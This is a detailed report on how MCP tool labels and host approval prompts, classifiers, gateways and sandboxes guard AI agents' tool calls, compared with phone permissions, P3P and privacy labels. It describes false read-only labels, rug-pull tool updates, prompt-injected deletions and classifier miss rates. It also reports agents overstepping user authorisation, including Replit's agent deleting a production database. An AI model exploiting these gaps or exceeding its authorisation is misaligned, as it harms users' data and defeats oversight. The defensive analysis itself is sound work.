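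A host that follows the schema's defaults and ignores every label from an unknown server already treats each of that server's tools as potentially destructive and asks before running it, so a warning label changes very little. The label matters more in a host that normally runs tools without asking. Even there, it mainly protects people who use honest servers, since an attacker has no reason to add it. That protection is still worth having, because a model can call an honest server's tool by mistake or after a prompt injection.

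An extra prompt may also do more harm than the few seconds' delay assumed in the argument. A user who has approved thirty harmless calls may approve the thirty-first without reading it. An attacker could encourage this by labelling a dozen harmless tools destructive and waiting for the user to choose "always allow".

Yao and colleagues estimated how many false alarms would result from a cautious policy in which every host asks the user before calling any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. They based the estimate on tools that their software had flagged as possibly destructive but that a closer reading of the code showed were not. By default, 25 popular applications ask the user in 32.5% of their pairings with these tools, and under the cautious policy they would ask in 82.6%.

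In return, a destructive tool would run without approval only in the 5.4% of pairings where it has a reassuring label. That figure rises to at least 10.6% when the study includes destructive tools that its software missed. A host could catch some of these cases by exempting only read-only tools from approval and ignoring `destructiveHint: false`, though users would then see even more prompts. The study assumes that servers are honest, but a malicious server could put a reassuring label on every tool.

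If a host shows a special warning only for tools labelled destructive, users may come to read an ordinary prompt as a sign that the tool is fairly safe. A malicious server can then get the ordinary prompt by leaving the label off. The host could prevent this by showing the same warning for unlabelled tools, but those are so common that they would trigger most of the warnings.

The asymmetry supports a fairly narrow rule: a label from an unknown author should never reduce the checking a tool would otherwise get. It doesn't imply that the host should show a warning every time it can.

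### When is it worth skipping the prompt?

A host can compare the two costs directly. It should skip the prompt only if

P(harm | label, server) × loss < cost of asking

where the first term is the probability that the call does harm, given the label and the server it comes from. How far a label changes that probability depends on how its author uses labels.

Suppose half of all tools are read-only. A careful developer puts the read-only label on 99 in 100 of those and, by mistake, on 1 in 100 of the tools that change something, so 1 in 100 of this developer's read-only labels is false. An attacker puts the label on every tool, so half of the attacker's labels are false. That is the same as the share of all tools that change something, so the attacker's label gives the host no information.

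The numbers for the other terms are invented. Suppose the possible loss is $500 worth of work and a prompt costs 5 cents, or about five seconds of someone's time at $36 an hour. A tool with a mistaken read-only label causes the loss in 1 call in 50, and an attacker's tool causes it in 1 call in 10. Colleagues check an in-house server's labels against the code and leave only 1 in 1,000 false. Directory reviewers keep attackers out but miss the careful developers' mistakes. Attackers run 1 in 25 unknown servers, and careful developers run the rest.

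For the directory server, the expected loss is 1/100 × 1/50 × $500, or 10 cents a call. The same calculation for all three gives:

| Server | Read-only labels that are false | Expected loss per call | Skip a 5-cent prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 1 in 1,000 | 1 cent | Yes |
| Reviewed directory | 1 in 100 | 10 cents | No |
| Unknown | About 1 in 20 | About $2 | No |

The answer for the in-house server would change if the possible loss were more than $2,500. The directory server is close to the threshold, and the host could skip its approval prompts if fewer than 1 in 200 of the server's read-only labels were false. An audit of real labels would help host developers decide cases like this one.

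An estimate of one attacker per 25 unknown servers is probably too high for the official registry. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 registry servers for known patterns and found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model. The scan didn't look for false hints, so it is only weak evidence that servers give honest ones. But even if attackers ran only one unknown server in 1,000, the expected loss would be about 15 cents a call, two-thirds of it from honest mistakes, so the host should still ask for approval.

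Under this rule, a host should also act on a warning label from a trusted server. If the model picks the wrong file once in every 500 calls to an in-house `delete_file`, the expected loss is $1 a call, well above the cost of a prompt.

However, the rule overstates the benefit of a prompt, because it assumes that the user would refuse every harmful call. An approval prompt shows the tool's name and inputs, but an attacker can name a tool `get_weather`, and a call to it with the input "Paris" looks harmless. If users refuse only 1 in 50 such calls, asking costs 5 cents and saves about 4 cents of the roughly $2 at stake. Skipping the prompt would then be slightly cheaper, but that doesn't justify running the tool. The host would do better to refuse the server, or to confine it so that it can't reach anything worth $500.

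### What can "trusted" rest on?

The usual evidence that a server can be trusted is that the user installed it, which proves little more than that the user wanted what it offered. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) reports a small user study in which 15 of 20 participants chose at least one malicious server and most put functionality ahead of security. Only one participant identified all four malicious servers, even though the researchers had warned participants that some were present.

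Popularity doesn't seem to be much help either. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars on GitHub, where developers share code, and the number of security weaknesses that the scanner found. (Most of those weaknesses were servers open to the network without proper protection, so the result may not carry over to labels.)

Common ownership is a better basis for trusting a label. A company that runs both the host and the server can read the code, correct a false label and hold its author responsible. The maintainers say that a company can base policy on annotations from its internal servers, whereas those from a random server on the internet are "informational at best". Common ownership is good reason to think the author is honest, but honest authors can make mistakes, so someone still has to check the labels.

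A secure connection doesn't show that a server is trustworthy either. Its certificate only shows that the host reached the address it asked for, and *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that a certificate for `evil.example` can be valid. OAuth, a common standard for granting access to online services, lets the user authorise access to the server but doesn't show whether the server is a suitable source of tools.

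**Directory review** means that someone other than the author examined the server at a particular time. Anthropic warns that even its "Verified" label isn't the result of a security audit and that developers can change their tools afterwards. A host could reasonably give a reviewed label more weight than an unreviewed one, but how much more depends on whether the reviewers compared the label with what the tool does.

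A digital signature lets a host check that the holder of a particular secret key signed exactly this tool definition. *ETDI* (2025) proposes signed definitions for MCP, and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, also recommends them. A signature proves where a label came from and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the label is true. If a publisher signs a definition of `delete_file` that has `readOnlyHint: true`, the signature will be valid and the tool will still delete files. Signing does make lying riskier for the publisher, because a host that catches one false label can reject everything signed with the same key.

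**Pinning** means accepting one version of a server and refusing any other until someone approves it. This shows that the server is the one somebody approved, but if nobody examined that version, pinning preserves any flaws in it. For a package on the user's computer, a pin can cover the code as well as the label, although *MCP-38* notes that some servers load further code while they run. With a remote server, the host can store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool definition, but it can't see the server's code.

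These methods work better together. A reviewer can check that a label is true, a signature can show that the reviewed definition came from the expected publisher, and a pin can keep a local package from changing afterwards.

### When a tool changes after approval

The specification allows a server's list of tools to change. A server that has declared support for change notifications SHOULD send them to clients that subscribe, but the tools page doesn't require the host to ask the user again. As *Attested Tool-Server Admission* observes, a host that admits a server in effect also admits every tool the server lists later.

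*ETDI* describes how an attacker could exploit this with a tool called "Daily Wallpaper". The user installs and approves a harmless first version. The provider then changes the tool so that it also searches the user's Documents folder for files containing financial keywords and uploads them, while keeping the name and version number the same. A client that identifies the tool only by these would not show a new approval prompt. This kind of attack is called a **rug pull**.

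Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry and found that the advertised description, packages or remote addresses had changed in 51.1%. In 40.6%, at least one change left every identifier the same, though in most of these only a description had changed. More worryingly, 370 servers kept the same registry name while a remote address moved to a different domain. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

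Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a check at installation could be out of date within a day. But none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains tool definitions, so these figures don't measure how often developers change hints.

OpenAI controls part of this risk in its ChatGPT directory. It locks an app's tool list when the developer submits the app, according to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. *How to submit your app to the ChatGPT directory*, a guide by the app-hosting company Alpic, says that after publication OpenAI scans the server daily and keeps new tools unavailable until it approves them. But tool calls still go to the developer's live server, so a developer could replace the code behind `list_files` without changing its approved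 read-only label.

Asking the user again after every change would bring back the problem of too many prompts. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* instead specifies software that checks traffic between agents and MCP servers, compares each tool's schema with a stored baseline, and grades the changes by severity. A host could grade changes to hints similarly. It can accept a newly added destructive label at once, but if an update changes `delete_file` from destructive to read-only, it should keep the old label until someone approves the change. Otherwise the only visible effect might be that a prompt stops appearing, which few users would notice.

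### What can hints add to other checks?

Some developers conclude that annotations don't provide security, because a label is a promise from the party the host needs protection from. Adding more kinds of labels only lets that party make more promises. These critics ask who enforces each one. For example, a document converter without network access can't upload a file, whatever its open-world hint is set to.

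The maintainers agree that a host should get its guarantees from network controls or sandboxing. If a proposed annotation is useful only when it's true, they would rather enforce the property elsewhere, such as in the system that grants permissions. But they also argue that hints don't have to be perfectly reliable if a company's policy enforcement software checks them against other signals.

Other signals can support a server's label only if some of them come from outside the server. A tool's name, title, description and hints all come from the same source, so their agreement proves little. A mismatch is more informative. A tool named `delete_file` with a read-only label deserves an approval prompt, whoever wrote it. Shi and colleagues recommend that clients run consistency checks before offering a tool to the model, and that they disable or avoid a tool that departs from its description.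 A client needs independent evidence to detect such a departure, such as the operating system's record of which files the tool changed.

Confining the server can matter more than any of these checks. If the host gives the unknown server in the table access only to a copy of the Downloads folder, the most the user can lose falls from $500 to $5. The expected loss falls from about $2 a call to about 2 cents, which is less than the cost of a prompt. The host could then reasonably use the read-only hint to decide which calls to interrupt, because a false label would do little damage. If the server has access to the real folder and the host skips the prompt anyway, only the label protects the user's files, and the critics are right that a label can't protect them.

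## What do phone permissions, extension manifests and privacy labels show about self-declared metadata?

Phones, browsers and app stores relied on developers to describe their own software long before MCP did. How well this worked depended largely on whether the platform enforced the description. An Android app that hasn't declared access to the user's contacts can't read them. But if the user lets an app use their location for one purpose, the app can also send it to an advertiser, even if its store label says that it doesn't collect location data.

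### Declarations that the platform enforces

An Android developer lists the permissions an app needs in a **manifest**, a file packaged with the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) describes the system in Android 2.2, which had 134 permissions. An app with the `SEND_SMS` permission can send text messages. The operating system stops apps without it from doing so, which means nobody has to trust the developer's declaration.

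Because Android enforces permissions, an app whose manifest omits `SEND_SMS` can't send texts, whoever wrote it. If the manifest includes the permission, the app may send many texts or none. MCP doesn't provide the same assurance for a tool marked `readOnlyHint: true`. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) contrasts Android, whose operating system enforces permissions at the points where apps reach a resource, with MCP, where each server has to write its own authorization logic.

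Even Android enforces permissions only for the resources it protects. Felt and colleagues found that every app could view or edit the photo library without any permission. Permissions also don't control what an app does with the data it can access. An app that is allowed to read the address book and use the internet can upload the address book.

The system also encourages developers to request too many permissions, because an app breaks without a permission it needs but works fine with extra ones. According to Felt and colleagues, users saw permission warnings for about 90% of apps. Many of those apps had good reasons for their requests, but warnings this common don't help users identify harmful apps.

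MCP servers would have the same problem. *AgentBound* (2025) proposes manifests for them and describes servers using Android's permission vocabulary. 90.5% of the manifests included the internet permission. One developer who reviewed a manifest generated by the paper's software pointed out that it granted file access the server didn't need.

Felt and colleagues tested whether people read Android's permission lists. They surveyed 308 users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, and interviewed another 25 in a coffee shop. They hid the security purpose of the interviews and asked each person to install a coupon app on their own phone. Of the 24 interviewees included in the results, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten had never noticed them. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked during their last installation. The proportions are similar,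 though a sample of 24 is too small to support a firm conclusion by itself.

Few people understood the permissions either. Each survey respondent answered three of eleven questions about what a permission allows, and only eight of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, though 53% of answers included at least one correct choice. The wording caused some of the confusion. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". About 32% of respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card, while 35% knew it let the app place calls.

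The permission lists helped some people. A fifth of the interviewees described cancelling an installation because of permissions. The operating system also blocked undeclared access for everyone, including people who had never noticed the list.

Android 6.0, released in 2015, moved requests for sensitive resources such as the camera, contacts and location from installation to when an app needs them. Users can now refuse one request and keep the app, whereas before they had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Developers still declare these permissions in the manifest, which Android enforces, so the prompt is an additional check. Prompts also give developers a reason to request fewer permissions, because each one interrupts users, who may refuse. Android grants internet access, which most apps want, without asking the user.

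Similarly, a Chrome extension's manifest lists the browser functions and websites it requests access to, and the browser withholds the rest. Developers ask for too much here as well. The author of a spelling checker can't predict where people will write, so the extension may request access to every website. If an update adds a permission that needs a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission. MCP's specification has no such rule for a tool whose label changes.

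### Declarations that are only claims

The **Platform for Privacy Preferences** (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2002, let websites describe their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. A site could send a **compact policy**, a string of short codes, with a cookie (a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser and can use to recognise a visitor). For example, `TEL` meant that the site might use the data for telemarketing, and `NID` meant that it kept nothing that could identify the visitor.

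Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes much as a host might use hints. By default, versions 6 to 8 rejected a third-party cookie, such as one from an advertiser on a news page, if it came without a compact policy. They also rejected it if the site declared in the policy that it collected personal information without giving users a choice. But the browser couldn't check what a site did with the data, so a site could get its cookie accepted by sending codes that met the browser's rules, whether or not they were true.

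For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 (about 34%). They counted only errors visible in the codes themselves: invalid codes, missing codes and contradictions, such as `NID` together with `TEL`. Internet Explorer ignored invalid codes and didn't check for missing ones, so it left cookies unblocked for 98% of the faulty policies. Amazon's entire policy was the invalid code `AMZN`, and Facebook's had been `HONK` the year before.

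Some of the bad policies came from published advice. Microsoft's support site recommended the invalid policy `CAO PSA OUR` as a workaround for a problem with cookies in framed pages. The researchers found it 2,756 times, nearly a quarter of all the faulty policies. A post on the O'Reilly blog recommended another string to get cookies past any privacy setting, and 4,360 sites in the sample used it. That string contains no formal error, so those sites aren't part of the 34%. The researchers checked 30 of these sites by hand. They couldn't find a human-readable privacy policy on 15, and on the other 15 the policy didn't match the codes.

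The sample wasn't random, and a few companies with many sites weigh heavily in it. If we count domains instead of sites, the share with errors falls to 24%. But both figures leave out policies that are well formed but false.

The P3P specification required statements to be made in good faith, and regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding. In January 2002, Cranor (2002) objected to a proposed policy that would pass Internet Explorer's filter but include an extra code that in effect meant "just kidding". She wrote that many people expected the US Federal Trade Commission to consider the policy deceptive. By September 2010, the commission hadn't acted against any company over a deceptive machine-readable policy.

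Apple's app store introduced privacy labels in 2020 and Google's did in 2022, according to *PrivPRISM* (2026). Developers fill in a form about the data their app collects, and the store shows a summary to people deciding whether to install it.

*AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of these labels against what apps do. It covered 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. The headset has no interface for automated testing, so the researchers built a Bluetooth device that imitates a mouse and keyboard. Their software used it to explore each app for 20 minutes while they recorded the network traffic. 247 of the apps sent traffic. The researchers found 1,785 mismatches between the traffic and the labels. In 1,127 cases the label omitted a type of data that the app sent, and in the other 658, spread over 64 apps, the label listed that data as not collected.

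Apple also has a privacy manifest, a file that developers submit with the app. Unlike an Android manifest, it doesn't stop the app from sending data it hasn't declared. One true-or-false entry, much like a tool hint, states whether the app tracks users. Only 84 of the apps had such a file, and 23 of those set the entry to false but still sent data to known tracking domains.

Much of this is probably carelessness. Most of the undisclosed traffic came from other companies' code that developers had built into their apps, for example to analyse usage or manage subscriptions. Xiong and colleagues wrote to the developers of 119 apps and received ten replies. Four developers had relied on the documentation for that code, and four disputed the findings or how the researchers classified the data. But Apple reproduced the findings. MCP server developers also build on other people's code, so they could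 mislabel a tool in the same way.

The headset study also gives limited evidence about enforcement. The operating system controls access to the cameras and eye tracking, and the researchers saw no raw sensor data leave any app. But few apps may have had a use for that data, since only 39 of the 374 app files examined linked to a sensor component that requires the user's authorisation.

The evidence from Google Play is similar but less direct. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Bello and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels of 6,051 apps with the developers' privacy policies and found that about a third of the disclosures disagreed. Over 90% of apps had at least one inconsistency, but that sounds worse than it is, because the study compared 14 categories of data, once for collection and once for sharing, and a single mismatch was enough. The study can't show whether the label or the policy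 was wrong. *PrivPRISM* cites earlier research on nearly 5,000 Android apps, which found that 81% misrepresented their data practices.

Some developers err on the side of caution and declare more data than their apps collect. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined 70 privacy labels and judged that 11% reported too much and 13% too little.

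### Are tool hints any better placed?

| System | Who writes the declaration | Who checks it | What a false one costs | What the software gains by lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android permissions | App developer | Operating system, at each access | Undeclared access fails | Nothing, if it leaves out a permission it needs |
| Extension manifests | Extension developer | Browser, at each access | Undeclared access fails | Nothing, if it leaves out a permission it needs |
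| P3P compact policies | Website | Nobody; the browser only read the codes | Legal risk, but no US action by 2010 | Its cookies get through |
| Privacy labels | App developer | The store, to some extent | Correction or removal, if someone notices | A more attractive store page |
| Tool hints | Server developer | Some directories | Rejection or removal, if someone notices | Fewer approval prompts |

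Tool hints most resemble P3P. Software reads both P3P compact policies and tool hints automatically and may drop a safeguard because of them, whereas privacy labels mainly inform people. Both systems also put pressure on developers to declare something. Internet Explorer rejected third-party cookies without a policy, and a host that follows MCP's defaults asks the user before calling a tool without hints. Under P3P, many sites responded by sending whatever codes got their cookies accepted. The pressure on MCP developers still seems weak, since most servers in Afsar's random sample provide no hints, but it will grow if more hosts use hints to skip prompts.

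MCP has two advantages over P3P. First, its defaults treat a missing hint as a risk, whereas Internet Explorer treated a missing P3P code as harmless. Second, a tool whose label the host doesn't trust still works once the user approves the call, while a rejected cookie could break a website. Developers therefore have less to gain by lying, and hosts can be stricter.

Companies that run hosts may also have more leverage than browser makers had, because a website didn't need Microsoft's approval to reach people. Anthropic may test the software in its directory and remove it at any time for any reason. A listing is worth keeping, since Claude can recommend listed connectors to users during a chat.

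But certification did little to reduce errors in P3P policies. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 391 sites with compact policies, and Leon and colleagues found errors in 34.3% of them, compared with 33.7% for all sites. TRUSTe evidently wasn't checking the codes, even for errors that a simple script could find. Apple has at least as much control over its store as Anthropic has over its directory, and outside researchers still found that network traffic contradicted claims in hundreds of privacy labels.

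Sandboxing could make hints enforceable, as Android permissions are. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every server in a container or virtual machine where it can write only to designated folders and connect only to approved addresses. A host could tie these limits to the hints by running any tool labelled read-only without write access. If `delete_file` were falsely labelled read-only, the call would fail without deleting the file, so the developer would gain nothing from the false label.

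A sandbox normally encloses a whole server, whereas hints describe individual tools. The file server needs write access for `delete_file`, so `list_files` has it too. The host could avoid this by running a second copy of the server without write access and sending it all calls to read-only tools. *AgentBound* works at the server level. It enforces the server's manifest and prompts the user at run time when the server needs something more, such as a particular environment variable (a setting that may hold a password).

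None of this works for a remote server, because the host can't restrict what happens on someone else's machine. For an online customer database, the user would have to rely on a read-only login, as with `query_sql`, and the company that runs the database may not offer one.

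## How do host applications decide when to ask?

A false read-only label can remove an approval prompt only if the host uses labels to decide when to ask, and most hosts don't. Yao and colleagues traced an ordinary tool call through the source code of 41 open-source hosts with their default settings. Only Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, relies mainly on the labels. The rest prompt for nearly every call, prompt for none or, in one case, leave the decision to a language model.

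### The rule in Codex CLI

Codex CLI prompts the user unless a tool is labeled either read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. The table shows how this rule, an earlier version of it, and a stricter optional mode called `writes` treat five tools. A dash marks a missing hint.

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world | Code of February 2026 | Default in late 2026 | `writes` mode |
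|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `web_search` | true | false | true | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `create_record` | false | false | false | Runs | Runs | Prompts |
| `send_email` | false | false | true | Prompts | Prompts | Prompts |
| `delete_file`, mislabelled | true | true | false | Prompts | Prompts | Prompts |
| `get_current_time` | – | – | – | Runs | Prompts | Prompts |

The developer of `send_email` has read the schema literally and labelled the tool non-destructive, but the open-world hint still triggers a prompt. This partly makes up for the lack of a hint about whether the user can undo an action. The open-world hint wouldn't help with a `make_payment` tool whose developer regards the company's own payment system as a closed domain, so Codex would run that tool without asking.

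The mislabelled `delete_file` is marked both read-only and destructive. Under the schema, a client would treat it as read-only, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that a tool marked destructive always requires approval, whatever its other hints are. This rule is fairly recent; on 20 February 2026, *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* (colby-oai, 2026) rewrote the check and reversed a test that had expected such a tool to run without approval.

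The February code responded only to hints that a server had explicitly set. It required no approval for a tool without hints, so a `drop_table` tool with none would have run without approval, just as `get_current_time` did. The current rule prompts for both.

OpenAI added `writes` mode on 7 July 2026. According to *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), it exempts from approval prompts only tools that are marked read-only and not marked destructive. A false `destructiveHint: false` therefore no longer helps a server avoid a prompt, but a false `readOnlyHint: true` still does. Neither version of the rule depends on who wrote the label, so a malicious server can get the same exemption as an honest one.

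### Hosts that prompt for everything or nothing

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and the code editor Zed prompt the user before every ordinary MCP call, regardless of how the tool is labelled. A server therefore can't avoid the prompt with a false label, but users also have to approve harmless look-ups. VS Code makes exceptions for tools marked read-only and for servers it runs in a sandbox. Crush, another command-line agent, exempts five tools belonging to one gateway. When Yao and colleagues ran Crush and Codex CLI interactively against a test server, both showed a dialog before the call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog stopped the call.

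Most of the 41 hosts have no approval step by default. They include the coding assistant Cline, the chat application LibreChat and all 16 agent SDKs in the study, which are kits for building agents. Their makers leave approval to the developer. Seven SDKs have an approval option that is off by default, five let the developer insert their own code before each call, and four have neither. An agent copied from an SDK's minimal example can therefore delete a customer record without human approval.

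A few of these hosts have narrower checks. LobeHub prompts for shell commands on a blacklist and for paths to credential files, and Kilo Code prompts in its planning and question-answering modes. Neither check would trigger a prompt for an ordinary call to `delete_file` on a user-added server, at least in the default mode.

In 39 of the 41 hosts, the destructive hint had no effect on whether an ordinary call ran. The Model Context Protocol maintainers said in March 2026 that confirmation is the most common use of annotations. That may well be true among hosts that use annotations at all, but it makes the practice sound more widespread than it is. Claude isn't among the 41 because its applications are closed-source, but Anthropic's directory rules do tie Claude's prompts to annotations.

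The maintainers also wrote that no client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The claim about filtering soon needed qualifying. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* reports that by April 2026, Codex users could set `destructive_enabled = false` for an app to block any of its tools labelled destructive. There is less evidence about what approval prompts show, because Yao and colleagues recorded only whether a prompt appears. The Codex desktop app can now show a risk level for a call, but that rating comes from a reviewing model, not from the server's label.

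The closest thing to a filter that the maintainers found in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled. It limits GitHub's MCP server to tools that only read data. The user decides once, in advance, and the model can't call a write tool by mistake because the server doesn't offer any. The user has to trust GitHub to have classified its tools correctly, but this adds little to the trust that people who keep code on GitHub already place in it.

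### Letting a model decide

A **classifier** is a model that sorts inputs into categories, here calls to allow and calls to block. Qwen Code, a coding agent based on Gemini CLI's code, uses one by default instead of Gemini CLI's prompts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gained a similar "auto mode" in March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

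According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and searches run immediately in that mode. Edits inside the project folder do too, because the user can review those changes later through version control. Most other actions, including calls to outside tools, go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the calls it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding.

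The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Suppose a downloaded text file contains an instruction to delete the user's tax records. The classifier receives the user's request to "tidy up my Downloads folder" and the agent's call to delete files in a different folder, but not the attacker's text. Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations, which might otherwise lead the classifier to approve a bad call. A tool call doesn't include the server's hints, so a false hint shouldn't influence the decision either.

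Anthropic published these error rates:

| Error | Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, in employees' real work | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions allowed, from real sessions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed, in generated tests | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With both stages, Claude Code would wrongly block about four of every 1,000 harmless calls, instead of 85 with the first stage alone, but it would also allow more dangerous calls. The 17% figure is the most worrying because it comes from cases where Claude was trying to help and went beyond what the user had authorised. It is also the least precise, because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

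In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode suits people who would otherwise switch prompts off, and shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

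Later tests gave somewhat better results. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of dangerous commands (937 of 1,053) in a controlled study. The safety company Apollo Research also inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the test can't show much about what the classifier adds. The Codex results are more informative, because attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own reviewing model on. OpenAI has since released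 a new version of the reviewer.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives two reasons to be sceptical of such classifiers. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model judging it, and a vague request gives the judge little to compare an action with. Withholding tool results from the judge is a reasonable answer to the first objection, but Anthropic's account of its classifier's misses supports the second. The paper also reported in April 2026 that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That claim looks dated now that Claude Code and Qwen Code use classifiers by default, although Claude Code still combines its classifier with fixed rules and returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

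According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, examines an MCP call only if the call already needs approval, which can depend on the tool's annotations or on the approval mode. A call to a tool falsely labeled read-only can therefore run without either the user or Auto-review checking it. Claude Code normally sends calls to outside tools to its classifier regardless of the tools' labels. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex users can turn on Auto-review with a single option, `--approve-for-me`. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

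### Rules set by a company

An administrator can take the decision away from the user. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes how administrators on Enterprise and Edu plans choose which of a server's tools members can use. If an administrator switches off `delete_record`, no prompt can bring it back. ChatGPT works from a frozen copy of the tool list. When an administrator refreshes the list, new tools start switched off, and changes to existing tools appear as a comparison with the old version. These controls are much stricter than the MCP specification.

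For the tools that remain available, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and allow everything. The standard settings for a whole account or workspace don't include the last one. ChatGPT may also refuse an especially risky action without letting the user approve it.

Anthropic gives administrators similar control over Claude Code. They can set the default mode for everyone, turn auto mode off or add rules that block an action even if the user requests it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check will then replace many of the prompts in those sessions.

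Companies can also enforce approval outside the host, at a **gateway** that relays calls to their MCP servers. *The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026) describes one sold by TrueFoundry. When an agent calls a tool that the company has restricted, the gateway holds the call, notifies an approver, and returns a result whose `_meta` field marks the approval as pending. This is TrueFoundry's own convention, so a host that isn't built to handle it may treat the pending result as final. A gateway also can't control calls that reach the server by another route.

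Agent Port, another gateway, is stricter by default. According to its *Tool Approvals*, the gateway holds every call until a user approves it through a link, unless someone has set that tool to run without approval.

Gateways can also run a **policy engine**, software that applies a company's rules to each call. The maintainers' examples are "no destructive tools without approval" and a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. TrueFoundry's Wang advises against basing high-consequence rules on a server's description of itself. A company could classify its most dangerous tools by hand and use the servers' labels for the rest.

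### How long does one "yes" last?

Most approval prompts offer options beyond yes and no. Some let the user approve future calls, and the scope of that approval differs considerably between products.

| Control | What one approval covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, `writes` mode | One call | Immediately |
| Codex, "Allow for this session" | The same tool on the same server and connector | End of the session |
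| TrueFoundry, timed approval | The same tool on the same server, for the same requester | A set time |
| ChatGPT, "Allow low-risk actions" | Future low-risk actions through the same connected account | When the user changes the setting |
| Claude Code, allow rule | Any call that matches a pattern | When the user removes the rule |

The Codex session approval and TrueFoundry's timed approval apply to every call to a tool, whatever its inputs. Suppose a user connects an online drive to Codex, approves the deletion of one old draft and chooses "Allow for this session". If a prompt injection later makes the model delete the tax records from the same drive, the deletion won't need a new approval. Similarly, if a manager sees one record number and approves an agent's use of `delete_record` for an hour, the agent can delete any record it has access to during that hour. This matters less for a tool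 whose calls all have similar consequences, such as one that creates draft notes.

ChatGPT doesn't offer its broadest option, "Always allow", to members of a managed workspace or for actions that need extra safety review.

Allow rules in Claude Code can be very broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command starting with `python`. Since a Python script can delete files or send data, a rule like this permits almost anything. When auto mode is on, it ignores such broad rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. It still applies narrower rules, such as permission to run a code formatter.

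### When nobody is there to answer

Developers often run agents **headless**, meaning without an interactive user, for example to test new code overnight. If a call needs approval during such a run, the host can refuse it (**failing closed**) or run it without approval (**failing open**).

When no one is available to approve an action, Codex CLI refuses it. In a headless test by Yao and colleagues, for example, it refused to delete a note. Crush approves calls automatically in non-interactive runs, so the prompts a developer sees while testing an agent interactively won't appear when the same agent runs unattended. When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control to the user, or ends the run if it is headless.

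A **sandbox** can make many of these questions unnecessary. By default, the sandbox around Codex's commands confines writing to the current project and blocks network access. Codex asks only when a command needs to go beyond those limits. For an unattended run, a developer can use a read-only sandbox and turn off approval prompts, so the agent can inspect the project but can't change it.

The limits take some work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Mistakes in setting the limits can also cause damage. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which Wang, Li and Tian attribute to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task.

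These trade-offs help explain why the maintainers see two groups among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents prefer sandboxes because a prompt at 3 a.m. may hold up a job until morning. Frequent prompts can also lead people to bypass permission checks altogether. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards doing so.

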